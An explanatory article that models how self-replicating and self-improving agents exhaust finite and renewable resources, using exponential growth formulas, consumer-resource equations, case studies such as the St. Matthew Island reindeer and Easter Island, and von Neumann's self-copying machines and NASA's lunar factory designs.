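# Self-replication and self-improvement as drivers of resource use in a finite environment

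## Copies, consumption and a finite supply

In self-replication, a thing makes working copies of itself from what it finds around it. In self-improvement, an agent improves its own abilities or those of its successors. Both can increase resource use. Copying adds users, while improvement can change how much each user takes, how quickly it copies, or which supplies it can reach. Since the copies can usually copy themselves too, the increase compounds, and a supply that looks inexhaustible for one agent can run out within months.

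Population ecologists, mathematicians, space engineers, nanotechnologists, computer-security researchers, economists and AI researchers have all modeled this process. The small amount of arithmetic and the few terms their models share come first, followed by the models in chronological order.

### One agent and its copies

A computer program might have only one task, finding prime numbers, and start on a single machine that burns one unit of fuel a day. The program can install itself on another idle machine, and each copy also searches for primes and installs itself on more machines. Two machines that split the work find primes about twice as fast as one, and since there are infinitely many primes, the task has no natural end.

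This program is a replicator, which here means anything that makes working copies of itself from resources in its surroundings. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who introduced the word, used it more broadly for "anything in the universe of which copies are made", a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) discusses at length. A page in a photocopier meets this definition, even though the photocopier does all the copying. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) repeat two of Dawkins's finer distinctions. A replicator is active rather than passive if it influences its own chances of being copied, and germ-line rather than dead-end if its line of descendants can continue indefinitely.

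The prime-searching program is active and germ-line, and the second property greatly shortens the time a fuel supply lasts. If the original could install a helper every ten days but the helpers could not install any, the number of machines would grow linearly, and a store of a million units of fuel would last about twelve years. If the helpers can copy as well, the same store lasts about five months, as the calculation below shows.

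Every replicator needs outside help to copy itself. DNA needs elaborate molecular machinery, and a program needs a computer, electricity and other software, so deciding what counts as a copy takes some care. For AI agents, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete, working replica on other machines, made without human supervision. The replica must include the model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), the application code and the runtime environment. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use a similar test to count members of a population. A new system counts only when it is active and can help add further systems. Weights stored on a disk do not count, and a controller and its subagents count as one member if they act as one system. Crawley and Tanaka also let a population grow by recruiting existing AI systems,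 which adds members without replication in the strict sense.

A fixed objective is a goal that stays the same over time and that every copy inherits unchanged. In this example, the goal is to find primes. Whether a real agent with such a goal would keep gathering machines is a separate dispute. Replication time is the time one replicator needs to produce one working copy, including the time to gather what the copy requires. A capability gain is an improvement in what an agent can do, not an increase in the number of agents. For example, rewriting the program to test twice as many candidates per unit of fuel would be a capability gain.

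### Two growth rates that add

Total use of a resource equals the number of agents multiplied by the average use per agent:

U = N × u

This is an accounting identity. It is true by definition and explains nothing by itself, but it keeps growth in numbers apart from growth in appetite. When both factors grow, their growth rates add: if N grows at rate a and u at rate b, then U grows at rate a + b. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that brought such calculations to a wide public, has a simple case. World energy use per person was rising by 1.3 percent a year and population by 2.1 percent, so total energy use was rising by 3.4 percent. (Multiplying the yearly factors gives 3.43. The sum is exact only for growth that compounds continuously.)

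A capability gain can change the number of agents (N), the fuel each one uses, or neither. A more capable agent may use more fuel because it takes on more work, or less because it wastes less, and if it copies itself faster, N grows faster. Supply can be broken into factors in the same way. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

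Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by a constant percentage in each equal interval. Such a quantity takes the same time to double whatever its size. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the continuous growth rate. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, the physicist Bartlett (1978) gave an approximation that most people can do in their heads, which is 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. At 5 percent a year, a quantity doubles in about 14 years. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. This is a continuous growth rate of 0.916, the natural logarithm of 2.5, so the doubling time is 0.76 years, or about nine months.

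Replication time and doubling time are easy to confuse. They coincide if every agent finishes exactly one copy per replication time and no agent ever drops out. Real copying fails sometimes, and agents disappear. In the simplest model that Crawley and Tanaka offer, an attempt to add agents lasts a time τ, succeeds with probability q and adds κ agents on success, while a fraction μ of the population drops out over the same interval because budgets run out or someone shuts the agents down. The growth rate is then

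g = (κq − μ) / τ

If an attempt takes ten days, works half the time and adds one agent, and a tenth of the agents are lost every ten days, the growth rate g is 0.04 a day and the population doubles in about 17 days. If the success probability q falls below μ/κ, here one in ten, the population shrinks whatever its starting size. With certain success and no losses, the equation gives a doubling time of 6.9 days instead of ten, because it treats additions as continuous, with each fraction of a new agent contributing at once. A constant κ also assumes that computers, credentials and other inputs are not yet scarce, so exponential growth in this model applies while the population is still small relative to its surroundings.

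### How long a fixed stock lasts

A stock is the amount of a resource that exists at a given moment. Let the stock be S, let consumption start at C per day, and let it grow at rate g. After t days consumption runs at C·e^(gt) per day, and adding up all the days since the start gives a total of

(C/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The stock runs out when this total equals S. Solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + gS/C) / g

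Bartlett derived the same expression for fossil fuels and called the result the exponential expiration time. As g approaches zero, the expression reduces to S/C, the remaining stock divided by the current rate of use. It also covers shrinking consumption. If use falls fast enough, the logarithm is undefined and the stock never runs out.

Suppose the prime-searching program has a fuel store of 1,000,000 units, consumption starts at 1 unit a day, and the number of copies doubles every ten days. The growth rate g is then 0.693/10 = 0.0693 a day. This makes gS/C about 69,300, and its natural logarithm is 11.15, so the store lasts T = 11.15/0.0693, or about 161 days. At a constant 1 unit a day, it would last more than 2,700 years.

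| Day | Fuel burned per day | Fuel burned so far | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 32 | 450 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 14,800 | 1.5% |
| 130 | 8,192 | 118,000 | 12% |
| 140 | 16,384 | 236,000 | 24% |
| 150 | 32,768 | 473,000 | 47% |
| 160 | 65,536 | 945,000 | 95% |
| 161 | about 69,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

By day 100, more than three-fifths of the time has passed, but 98.5 percent of the fuel remains. Bartlett illustrated this pattern with bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. The bottle is 97 percent empty at 11:55 and still half empty at 11:59. Finding three more bottles would give the bacteria two more minutes.

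The size of the stock affects how long the fuel lasts only through its logarithm, so enlarging it adds little time. With 2,000,000 units the fuel lasts 171 days, one doubling time longer. A stock a thousand times the original size lasts 260 days. Slowing the growth extends the supply far more, and speeding it up shortens it correspondingly. With a doubling time of five days, the original stock lasts only 85 days. A capability gain that raises consumption per copy would also shorten the 161 days.

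The formula assumes, as Bartlett stated, that consumption grows at a constant rate until the last unit is gone and then drops abruptly to zero. This assumption is weakest near the end, when one would expect scarcity to slow growth, and half of the fuel goes in the final ten days. The effect on the result depends on when the slowing starts. If the copies stop multiplying once half the store is gone and keep consuming at the rate they have reached, the fuel lasts 165 days, only slightly longer than under the formula. If they stop when a tenth is gone, it lasts about 257 days.

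Minerals show the same sensitivity. In 1972 the Club of Rome report put known chromium reserves at 775 million tons, enough for 420 years at the current rate of mining. With consumption growing by 2.6 percent a year, the formula gave 95 years, or 154 years with five times the reserves. The report also gave results from a fuller model that included rising extraction costs, better mining technology and substitution of other metals. In that model consumption rose and fell in a bell shape, and the chromium lasted 125 years. Doubling the reserves added 20 years. The constant-growth formula therefore gave a lifetime about a quarter shorter than the fuller model did, for a resource whose buyers respond to its price. In both models, larger reserves lasted longer, but by much less than in proportion to their size.

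Even a very large supply S can run out within centuries if consumption grows exponentially. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the formula to the deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for nuclear fusion. It would last some 25 billion years at the present rate of world energy use, but only about 147 years if demand grew by 15 percent a year, their estimate of the recent growth in AI's electricity use. AI accounted for only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so 15 percent is much too fast for energy demand as a whole, at least at first. But the deuterium is still gone by 2200 in their simulation that lets AI and other demand grow at separate rates. Neither result is a plausible forecast. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after 67 years of such growth, and they list more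 ordinary obstacles that could limit growth sooner, such as more expensive electricity and a shortage of training text.

### Fuel, processors and forests

The discussion so far assumes a stock that only shrinks. Many resources can also be replenished, and what happens when a growing population reaches the limit depends on which kind of resource it uses.

Computing time is the important case for software. *Types of resources*, from a University at Buffalo lecture, defines a reusable resource as one that a single process can use at a time without depleting it, after which another process can use it. Processors and memory are examples. They limit how many agents can run at once, regardless of how much they have been used before. Suppose fuel were not a constraint but only a million machines existed, each with room for one copy of the program. The copies would fill them on about day 199. Growth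 would then stop, but nothing would have run out. The million copies could keep searching for primes as long as the machines lasted, and whenever one stopped, another could use its machine.

The maximum number of agents is the total capacity divided by the capacity each one occupies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate on this principle that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. When there are more agents than the capacity can serve, they interfere with each other. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), which studies small groups of AI agents competing for resources such as charging slots and bandwidth, reports that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether more sophisticated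 agents reduce overload or worsen it. Processors also need electricity, so a population limited by computing capacity may also be depleting a stock of fuel.

Other resources renew themselves, and their rate of regeneration sets how much a population can take indefinitely. Nachtrieb and Smith contrast the "tank" of a fuel deposit with the "flow" of sunlight, which nobody can exhaust but which arrives at a limited rate. A forest has both a tank and a flow. Suppose the program's machines burn wood from a forest that holds 1,000,000 units and regrows up to 1,000 units a day. For the first hundred days, the copies burn less than the forest can regrow, so it stays whole. Then their use passes 1,000 units a day, and on day 162 the last tree is gone. Although regrowth is a thousand times larger than the first agent's needs, it delays the forest's exhaustion by only one day.

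Even that is generous, because a shrinking forest does not keep regrowing at full speed. Farley (2012), in *Natural Capital*, distinguishes the materials an ecosystem supplies, which production uses up, from the services it performs at a given rate without being consumed. Producing seed for renewal is one of those services. The economist Herman Daly's rule for renewable resources, which Farley repeats, is that extraction must not exceed regeneration. A population that breaks this rule also reduces the next year's regrowth, because the trees it cuts for timber are the ones that supply the seed.

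## 1798–1998: Exponential growth and the limit set by regeneration

When harvesting shrinks a forest, the smaller forest slows the growth of the population that lives off it. Population theorists took more than a century to put both effects into equations. In their first models, the supply of a resource did not depend on how much of it the population used.

### From Malthus to the chemostat

In *An Essay on The Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, by repeated doubling, while its food supply grows arithmetically, by the same amount each time. If the population doubles every 25 years and food production rises by today's output in each of those periods, then after three centuries there are 4,096 times as many people and 13 times as much food. Population growth must stop long before that. Malthus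 expected the adjustment to be rough, and *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (Brander and Taylor, 1998) credits him with the idea that a population can overshoot its gains in productivity and then suffer a painful correction. But he assumed that the food supply grows by the same amount however many people eat from it.

In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst wrote an equation in which growth slows as the population fills up its surroundings:

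dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M)

Here r is the growth rate of a small population and M is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can sustain. A population far below M grows almost exponentially. At half of M the growth rate per head has fallen by half, and at M growth stops, which gives the curve its S shape. According to the bibliographical entry *Verhulst, Pierre François*, Verhulst introduced the name "logistic" in 1845, in a paper where he also assumed that growth is exponential for a definite time before it starts to slow.

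The equation has forecast populations poorly. Verhulst estimated Belgium's maximum population at 6.6 million in 1845 and at 9.4 million two years later, but more than 11 million people live there now. The American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve in 1920, which is why the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry is titled *Pearl-Verhulst logistic process*. They fitted it to United States censuses and found a ceiling of about 197 million, but the 1970 census counted 203 million. M is simply a number that makes the curve fit, and the equation has no terms for land, food or fuel, so it does not account for changes in them.

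In the mid-1920s, the mathematicians Alfred Lotka in the United States and Vito Volterra in Italy independently replaced the fixed limit on a population with a second equation for its food. Volterra wanted to know why predatory fish had become a larger share of the Adriatic catch during the First World War, when there was little fishing. In their model, predators catch prey in proportion to the number of each, turn the catch into offspring, and die at a constant rate. Both populations then rise and fall in endless cycles, with the predators lagging behind the prey. The simplest version still lacks a limit from regeneration, because without predators the prey would multiply exponentially forever.

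Jacques Monod, a French biologist, supplied measurements in the 1940s. He found that bacteria grow faster in richer broth, but only up to a point:

g = g_max × R/(h + R)

As the nutrient concentration R rises, the growth rate g approaches a maximum, g_max, because a cell can process only so much food. The constant h is the concentration at which growth runs at half that maximum.

In 1950 Monod and, independently, Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard described an apparatus for studying such growth, which Novick and Szilard named the chemostat. A pump feeds fresh nutrient into a vessel, and an overflow carries off liquid and cells at the same rate. Let D be the fraction of the vessel's contents that the flow replaces each hour. The culture settles where the cells grow exactly as fast as they wash out, and solving g = D gives the nutrient that remains:

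R = hD/(g_max − D)

With a maximum growth rate of 1 per hour, h of 10 milligrams per liter and half the contents replaced each hour, 10 milligrams of nutrient per liter remain uneaten. The formula does not include the concentration of the incoming feed. A richer feed produces more cells, which eat the nutrient down to the same level.

### One population and one resource

The next model combines these pieces. It applies Verhulst's limit to the resource and lets the consumers grow as Lotka's and Volterra's predators do:

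dR/dt = ρR(1 − R/K) − aRN

dN/dt = (eaR − d)N

R is the amount of the resource and N the number of agents. The first term, ρR(1 − R/K), is regeneration. A small stock regrows at the rate ρ, and a stock near its carrying capacity K hardly grows. Regrowth peaks at ρK/4, when the stock is half of K. The second term is the harvest. The acquisition rate a is the fraction of the stock that one agent takes per day, so an agent's daily take halves when the stock halves. In the second equation, e is the number of new agents that one unit of the resource can produce, and d is the share of agents that drop out each day.

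Suppose a forest holds K = 1,000 units of wood and regrows at ρ = 0.05 a day. Each agent has an acquisition rate a of 0.001, one unit of wood makes half an agent (e = 0.5), and a tenth of the agents fail each day (d = 0.1). In the untouched forest, an agent gathers one unit a day, so its replication time is two days, all spent gathering. Its average working life is ten days.

While the stock is still close to K, the population grows at the rate

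eaK − d = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a day

and doubles every 1.7 days. Growth stays close to exponential as long as the resource is abundant, the agents are too few to crowd one another, and losses stay constant. These conditions do not last long. By about day 10 a single founder has some 45 descendants, the stock is down by a tenth, and the growth rate has slipped from 0.4 to 0.35.

The population stops growing when eaR equals d. This happens at the resource level

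R* = d/(ea) = 0.1/0.0005 = 200

With 200 units left, an agent gathers a fifth of a unit a day and needs ten days for a copy, which is exactly its average working life, so each agent just replaces itself. For the resource to hold steady as well, regeneration must equal the harvest, and this fixes the final population:

N* = (ρ/a)(1 − R*/K) = 50 × 0.8 = 40

Neither ρ nor K appears in the formula for R*, as Brander and Taylor point out using the same two equations with different letters. A larger or faster-growing forest ends up with more agents, each living in the same scarcity. If K is smaller than R*, a population cannot establish itself.

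The logistic curve is a special case of this model. Suppose the resource adjusts instantly to whatever number of agents is present. Setting dR/dt to zero gives R = K(1 − aN/ρ), and putting this into the second equation produces

dN/dt = (eaK − d)N(1 − N/N*)

This is Verhulst's logistic equation, with r = 0.4 and M = 40. The carrying capacity, M, depends on five quantities: how fast the resource renews itself, how much of it the environment holds, and how the agents gather, convert and fail. The equation also assumes that the resource responds much faster than the population grows. It predicts that one agent's descendants would rise smoothly toward 40 and number about 37 by day 15.

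### Overshoot

The forest in the example takes weeks to regrow, and the full equations give a very different history. The population passes 40 between day 9 and day 10 and keeps growing, because more than 900 units of wood are still standing. It peaks at about 270 agents on day 20, as the stock falls below 200 units. The agents are then cutting 54 units a day, while the forest is regrowing 8. By about day 42, only around 20 units remain. The population keeps shrinking until the forest has recovered to 200 units, around day 100, when roughly one agent is left.

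This is overshoot, in which a population grows beyond what regeneration can sustain and then declines. In the equations, the population recovers from a single agent to a second, smaller peak. It then rises and falls in cycles of about 100 days, and the swings halve in size every 140 days until the population settles at 40. A real population that fell to one member could easily die out by chance.

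Overshoot happens here because the resource responds too slowly. The condition that Brander and Taylor derive for cycles around the resting point is, in the present letters,

ρ < 4(eaK − d) × eaK/d

In the example, the right-hand side is 8 per day, 160 times the forest's actual regrowth rate of 0.05. Faster early growth raises this threshold, so a regrowth rate that holds a slow-growing population steady may be far too low for a fast-growing one.

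With a resource that does not renew, ρ is zero and no positive population can last. Dividing one equation by the other then gives the size of the population at each stage of depletion:

N = N₀ + e(R₀ − R) − (d/a) ln(R₀/R)

N₀ and R₀ are the starting population and amount of resource. Without regeneration, a population that starts with one agent and 1,000 units peaks at 240, when 200 units remain. It dies out with about 7 units left, which are too thinly spread for the last agents to replace themselves. Regeneration raises the peak only to about 270. It doesn't make much difference until after the crash, and then only if enough of the resource survives to grow back.

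In the basic model the resource always recovers, since it can regrow from any remnant, however small. Taylor, in *Environmental crises*, later added a tipping point to the Easter Island model, past which both the resource and the population go extinct. In 1971 the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig showed that when consumers become satiated, a form of the saturation Monod measured, raising the resource's carrying capacity, K, can turn a steady balance into cycles that never die down.

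### The reindeer of St. Matthew Island

The best-known animal example of overshoot began in August 1944, when the US Coast Guard released 24 female and 5 male reindeer on St. Matthew Island, 128 square miles of tundra in the Bering Sea. The reindeer were emergency food for the men at a radio station, who soon abandoned it without shooting any of the animals. The island had no wolves and thick lichen, the reindeer's main winter food.

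The biologist David Klein visited the island in 1957, 1963 and 1966. *Note to File* (Lee, 2023) reprints his 1968 paper. Klein found 1,350 animals on the first visit, which meant the herd had grown by an average of 34 percent a year since its release, according to the Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958). In 1963 he counted 6,000, so the herd had grown by 28 percent a year since his first visit. There were now 47 reindeer per square mile, while earlier range studies had recommended at most 13 to 18. The lichen mat on the old winter range was seldom more than a centimeter deep, compared with 8 to 12 centimeters on a neighboring island without reindeer. Adults weighed about 40 percent less than in 1957.

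In 1966 Klein found 42 reindeer, and skeletons scattered across the tundra. The one male he could identify probably could not breed, there were no calves, and the herd later died out. The skeletons' long bones contained no marrow fat, which showed that the animals had starved, and the size of the unborn calves dated the deaths to late February and March 1964. Klein blamed the combination of the loss of the lichen, the number of reindeer competing for what remained, the herd's poor condition at the start of winter, and exceptionally deep snow.

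Miller, Barry and Calvert, in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), attribute the crash almost entirely to the snow. Klein had reported a fall from 75 to 60 calves per hundred cows between 1957 and 1963, which suggested that hunger was already slowing reproduction. Miller and his colleagues traced the figure of 75 to a small, unrepresentative sample and found a ratio of about 60 in both years. They argue that a herd short of food declines over several years, as another introduced herd did on nearby St. Paul Island, where it took twelve years to shrink almost to nothing. Caribou on Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, however, lost 83 percent of their number in the winter of 1996–97, even though there was only about one animal for every 30 square kilometers.

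Their correction of the calf counts is convincing, but their claim that the herd would have crashed even with abundant lichen is harder to accept. Nunivak Island had the deepest snow of its 20-year record that same winter, and Klein noted that many reindeer died there but most of the herd survived. Conditions on St. Matthew may have been worse, but nobody recorded the weather there. The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes how Klein and two climatologists reconstructed the winter in 2009. They found weeks of storms and concluded that deep, crusted snow had cut the animals off from an already depleted food supply, which seems the most likely explanation.

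The St. Matthew case also departs from the model. In the equations, growth slows to zero before any decline begins, and the population can never shrink faster than the loss rate d. If a tenth of the herd normally died each year, a fall from 6,000 to 42 would take about 50 years. The reindeer were still increasing quickly at the last count before the crash, and then nearly all of them died in one winter because d jumped. By Lee's account, only a tenth of the lichen had regrown two decades later. St. Matthew is strong evidence that a population can grow almost exponentially while it strips a resource that regrows slowly, but weaker evidence that depletion alone brings the numbers down.

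### Easter Island

Brander and Taylor built their model to explain what happened to the people of Easter Island, also known as Rapa Nui. According to archaeologists' accounts in the 1990s, Polynesians settled the island around the year 400, cut down its palm forest, raised hundreds of giant statues, and then declined into hunger and war before the first Europeans came in 1722.

In the model, the islanders are the consumers, and the forest and its soil are the resource. Brander and Taylor measure time in decades and set ρ at 0.04, K at 12,000, e at 4 and d at 0.1. Their acquisition rate, a worker's productivity times the share of labor spent on harvesting, is 0.000004. These values give a sustainable population of about 4,800. In the simulation, the population grows from 40 settlers to about 10,000 people after 900 years, then falls to about 3,800 by 1722. Dutch visitors that year estimated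 the island's actual population at 3,000.

Brander and Taylor also used the model to suggest why other Polynesian islands had no such history. Easter Island's palm needs 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, while the common palms elsewhere need seven to ten. When they raised the regeneration rate ρ from 0.04 to 0.35 and changed nothing else, the population peaked at 42,245 and settled at 41,927, a decline too small for archaeologists to detect.

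Much of the history used to fit the model has since been revised, and archaeologists now date the settlement to about 1250. The date matters a great deal because 40 people multiplying at the model's early rate, about 0.9 percent a year, need many centuries to become a burden on the forest. With the same parameters and a start in 1250, the model gives roughly 2,600 people in 1722, with the population still growing and more than nine-tenths of the resource intact. That population is close to what the Europeans saw, but the resource figure is badly wrong because the trees had gone. The model omits rats, which arrived with the settlers and probably helped to destroy the trees.

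The most direct test of a collapse comes from ancient DNA. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived before the slave raids and epidemics of the 1860s (*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, 2024). A severe drop in population leaves later generations with fewer distinct ancestors, which is detectable in their DNA. The team found one such drop, around the time of settlement, followed by steady growth. They also simulated many possible population histories, and those in which half or more of the population disappeared in the 1600s did not match the genomes. The best match had no collapse and growth below 0.3 percent a year, much slower than in Brander and Taylor's model.

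A milder decline remains possible, and the method tracks effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity, rather than the number of people. In Brander and Taylor's simulation, 38 percent of the peak population is left by 1722. A fall of that size is within the range the geneticists ruled out, but they tested sudden falls, and the simulated one takes about four centuries.

Archaeological evidence from the same year is less secure. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, searched satellite images for rock gardens, fields covered with stones to keep the soil moist and fertile. They found 0.76 square kilometers, where an earlier survey had estimated between 4.9 and 21.1, and concluded that the island could feed about 3,000 people. If the population was never much larger than that,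 it could not have collapsed from a large one. But their population table uses 760 hectares, ten times the 76 hectares (0.76 square kilometers) they found. At the same yields, gardens covering 76 hectares would feed fewer than 400 people. In Science News' *A new study challenges the idea*, other archaeologists objected that the survey had missed gardens on the volcano's slopes and that the estimate ignored other ways of farming.

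Studies of radiocarbon dates have reached opposite conclusions. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (2020) identifies declines that lasted several generations and ties them to climate and the loss of palms, while *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021) finds that the population withstood these changes. The genetic study is the strongest of the four because it tests for a collapse directly. Marshall (2026), in *What really happened on Easter Island?*, also reports that newer evidence contradicts the old story. The islanders lost their forest, but probably not most of their people. This doesn't weaken the equations, but Easter Island can no longer serve as their most famous human example.

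### Faster agents, thriftier agents and competition

All the agents in the forest example were alike. The table shows what happens if they improve, for different acquisition rates and conversion efficiencies, with everything else unchanged.

| Acquisition rate a | New agents per unit, e | Early growth per day | Final resource R* | Final population N* | Final harvest per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
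| 0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 500 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 20 | 4.9 | 0.98 |

A tenfold increase in the acquisition rate, from 0.001 to 0.01, raises early growth from 0.4 to 4.9 a day but cuts the final population from 40 to about 5. At the higher rate, the agents keep the forest at 2 percent of its capacity, where it regrows less than one unit a day. Brander and Taylor prove that faster acquisition raises the final population as long as the resource settles above half its carrying capacity, and lowers it once the resource settles below half. In this forest, an acquisition rate of 0.0004 supports the most agents.

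Doubling a and doubling e produce the same early growth, so the two improvements can't be told apart by measuring only that growth. They also leave the same amount of the resource at the end. But doubling e leaves twice as many agents as doubling a does, because each agent lives on half as much wood.

Even the figure of five agents in the last row is optimistic. The population first rises to about 450 in roughly two days. Only a tenth of those agents fail each day, so they keep cutting long after wood has become scarce. In the equations, the stock falls below a trillionth of a unit before the pressure eases and it can recover, but a forest made of whole trees would be gone by then.

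In a shared forest, such agents displace more moderate ones. The American ecologist David Tilman developed the rule in the 1970s and 1980s that when several consumers live on one limiting resource, the one that can survive on the least of it, and so has the lowest R*, displaces the others. Suppose the ordinary agents have settled at 200 units and a few agents of the tenfold kind arrive. The newcomers can grow at any level above 20. At 200 units they multiply at 0.9 a day, which pushes the stock down. At 20 units the ordinary agents shrink by 9 percent a day. The outcome does not depend on how many agents each type can sustain, so a type with a final population of 5 replaces one with a final population of 40.

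Stephen Hansen and Stephen Hubbell tested the rule in 1980 with bacteria in chemostats. They grew each strain alone, used its growth curve to calculate the least limiting nutrient it could live on, and then grew the strains in pairs. The strain with the lower requirement displaced the other, but two strains with nearly equal requirements coexisted.

The rule applies to a steady environment in which everyone draws on the same supply. In a boom, success depends on the early growth rate, so a different type may lead. Agents with an acquisition rate of 0.002 that fail at 0.3 a day would grow at 0.7 a day in an untouched forest and quickly outnumber the ordinary agents, which would grow at 0.4. But they need a stock of 300 units to replace themselves, so they disappear once the ordinary agents have brought it down to 200. If fires or new clearings keep resetting the forest, booms may recur too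 often for this to happen.

Using a resource efficiently helps little in either situation if it is slower. In 2001 Thomas Pfeiffer, Stefan Schuster and Sebastian Bonhoeffer examined this trade-off in living cells in *Cooperation and Competition in the Evolution of ATP-Producing Pathways*. Fermentation yields about 2 molecules of ATP, which carries energy within a cell, from each molecule of glucose. Respiration yields about 30 but works more slowly. A cell that ferments sugar can therefore get more energy per hour than a neighbor that respires, and it can also consume the sugar its neighbor saves.

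The forest model gives the same result. Suppose a wasteful type gathers ten times as fast as the ordinary agents but makes only a fifth as many copies from each unit, so a is 0.01 and e is 0.1. It grows at 0.9 a day in the full forest and survives on 100 units, so it beats the ordinary type both during the boom and afterward. The forest supports 4.5 agents when they are all of the wasteful type.

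Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer found in simulations that slow, efficient cells can still persist when space separates them from their competitors. An isolated patch of the example forest would hold 40 thrifty agents or 4.5 wasteful ones, so a thrifty patch has about nine times as many agents to colonize empty ground. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggested that this advantage helped bring about multicellular life, in which a cell's nearest neighbors are its relatives and the sugar it saves feeds them.

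## 1948–2013: Machines that build copies of themselves

Cells and reindeer build their offspring out of what they eat. From 1948 on, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann lectured on whether a machine could do the same, and he concluded that it was logically possible. NASA engineers later sketched a self-copying factory for the Moon, and physicists estimated how quickly self-copying probes could spread through the galaxy. Unlike the ecologists' equations, their work included the time it takes to build a copy and the distance to the next supply of materials.

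### Von Neumann's replicator

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes two common objections to self-copying machines. The first is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as an assembly line makes cars that cannot make an assembly line. The second is that a machine would need a description of itself to copy itself, and because that description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

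Von Neumann's design, as Freitas and Merkle set it out, has four parts. A constructor, A, builds whatever machine a description specifies. A copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller, C, runs the other two in the right order. The fourth part is a description of the first three, written φ(A + B + C). Copying then takes three steps:

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second φ(A + B + C).
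2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the original description and builds a new A, B and C.
3. The constructor attaches the second description to the new machine, which can then begin copying in its turn.

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to duplicate. The description covers only A, B and C. It does not need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it, and this avoids an endless regress.

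The scheme also answers the first objection. Suppose someone adds to the description a further device, D, that the constructor can build. The parent, which has no D, builds A + B + C + D and attaches a description that includes D. The offspring is more complex than its parent, and its own offspring will have D too. D might be a useful product or an improvement, in which case all the descendants gain an ability. If someone improved the machine but not its description, the improvement would disappear in the next generation.

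Biologists later found the same arrangement in living cells. Ribosomes follow the instructions in the genetic material to build proteins, while the enzyme DNA polymerase copies DNA without interpreting it. Copying alone can be much simpler, as when a crystal repeats its own pattern without any description. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann took on the harder problem of finding the least complexity a machine needs for its descendants to evolve.

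Von Neumann described a physical version only informally. It floats in a sea of spare parts, picks them up one at a time, and throws back any that do not match its instructions. For a rigorous proof, he moved the machine onto an endless checkerboard, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbors. He died in 1957 with the design unfinished. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) credits a later researcher, Thatcher, with completing the missing parts of the constructor. The proof settles whether a machine can, in principle, build a copy of itself, but both versions assume a ready supply of parts.

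### Closure

How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends on what its surroundings supply. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that replicates just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. This is easy because something else has already built nearly all of the copy. Engineers measure this dependence with closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a machine can produce itself.

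A machine can also depend on outside energy, or on outside information such as commands from human operators. For parts alone, Freitas and Merkle distinguish three requirements. The machine must be able to make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that closure would reach 90 to 96 percent. The rest, nicknamed "vitamin parts", would be items shipped from Earth that are light but hard to make, such as microchips and ball bearings. At 96 percent closure, each ton shipped is enough for 25 tons of machinery. If rockets deliver 4 tons of vitamin parts a year, the machines can add at most 100 tons a year, however many of them there already are, so growth is linear. Exponential growth would require the shipments to grow exponentially as well.

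### A factory for the Moon and another for the desert

In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that this would take 6,000 years if the machines made only solar cells, but less than 20 years if they first made more machines.

A summer study in 1980 turned this idea into a design. A 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon. Paving robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots dig a circular pit around it. One part of the factory separates the soil into chemical elements, another shapes these into parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells provides the initial 1.7 megawatts. The seed is 120 meters across. It takes a year to copy itself, so after ten years there would be about a thousand times as much machinery,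 drawing about 2 gigawatts.

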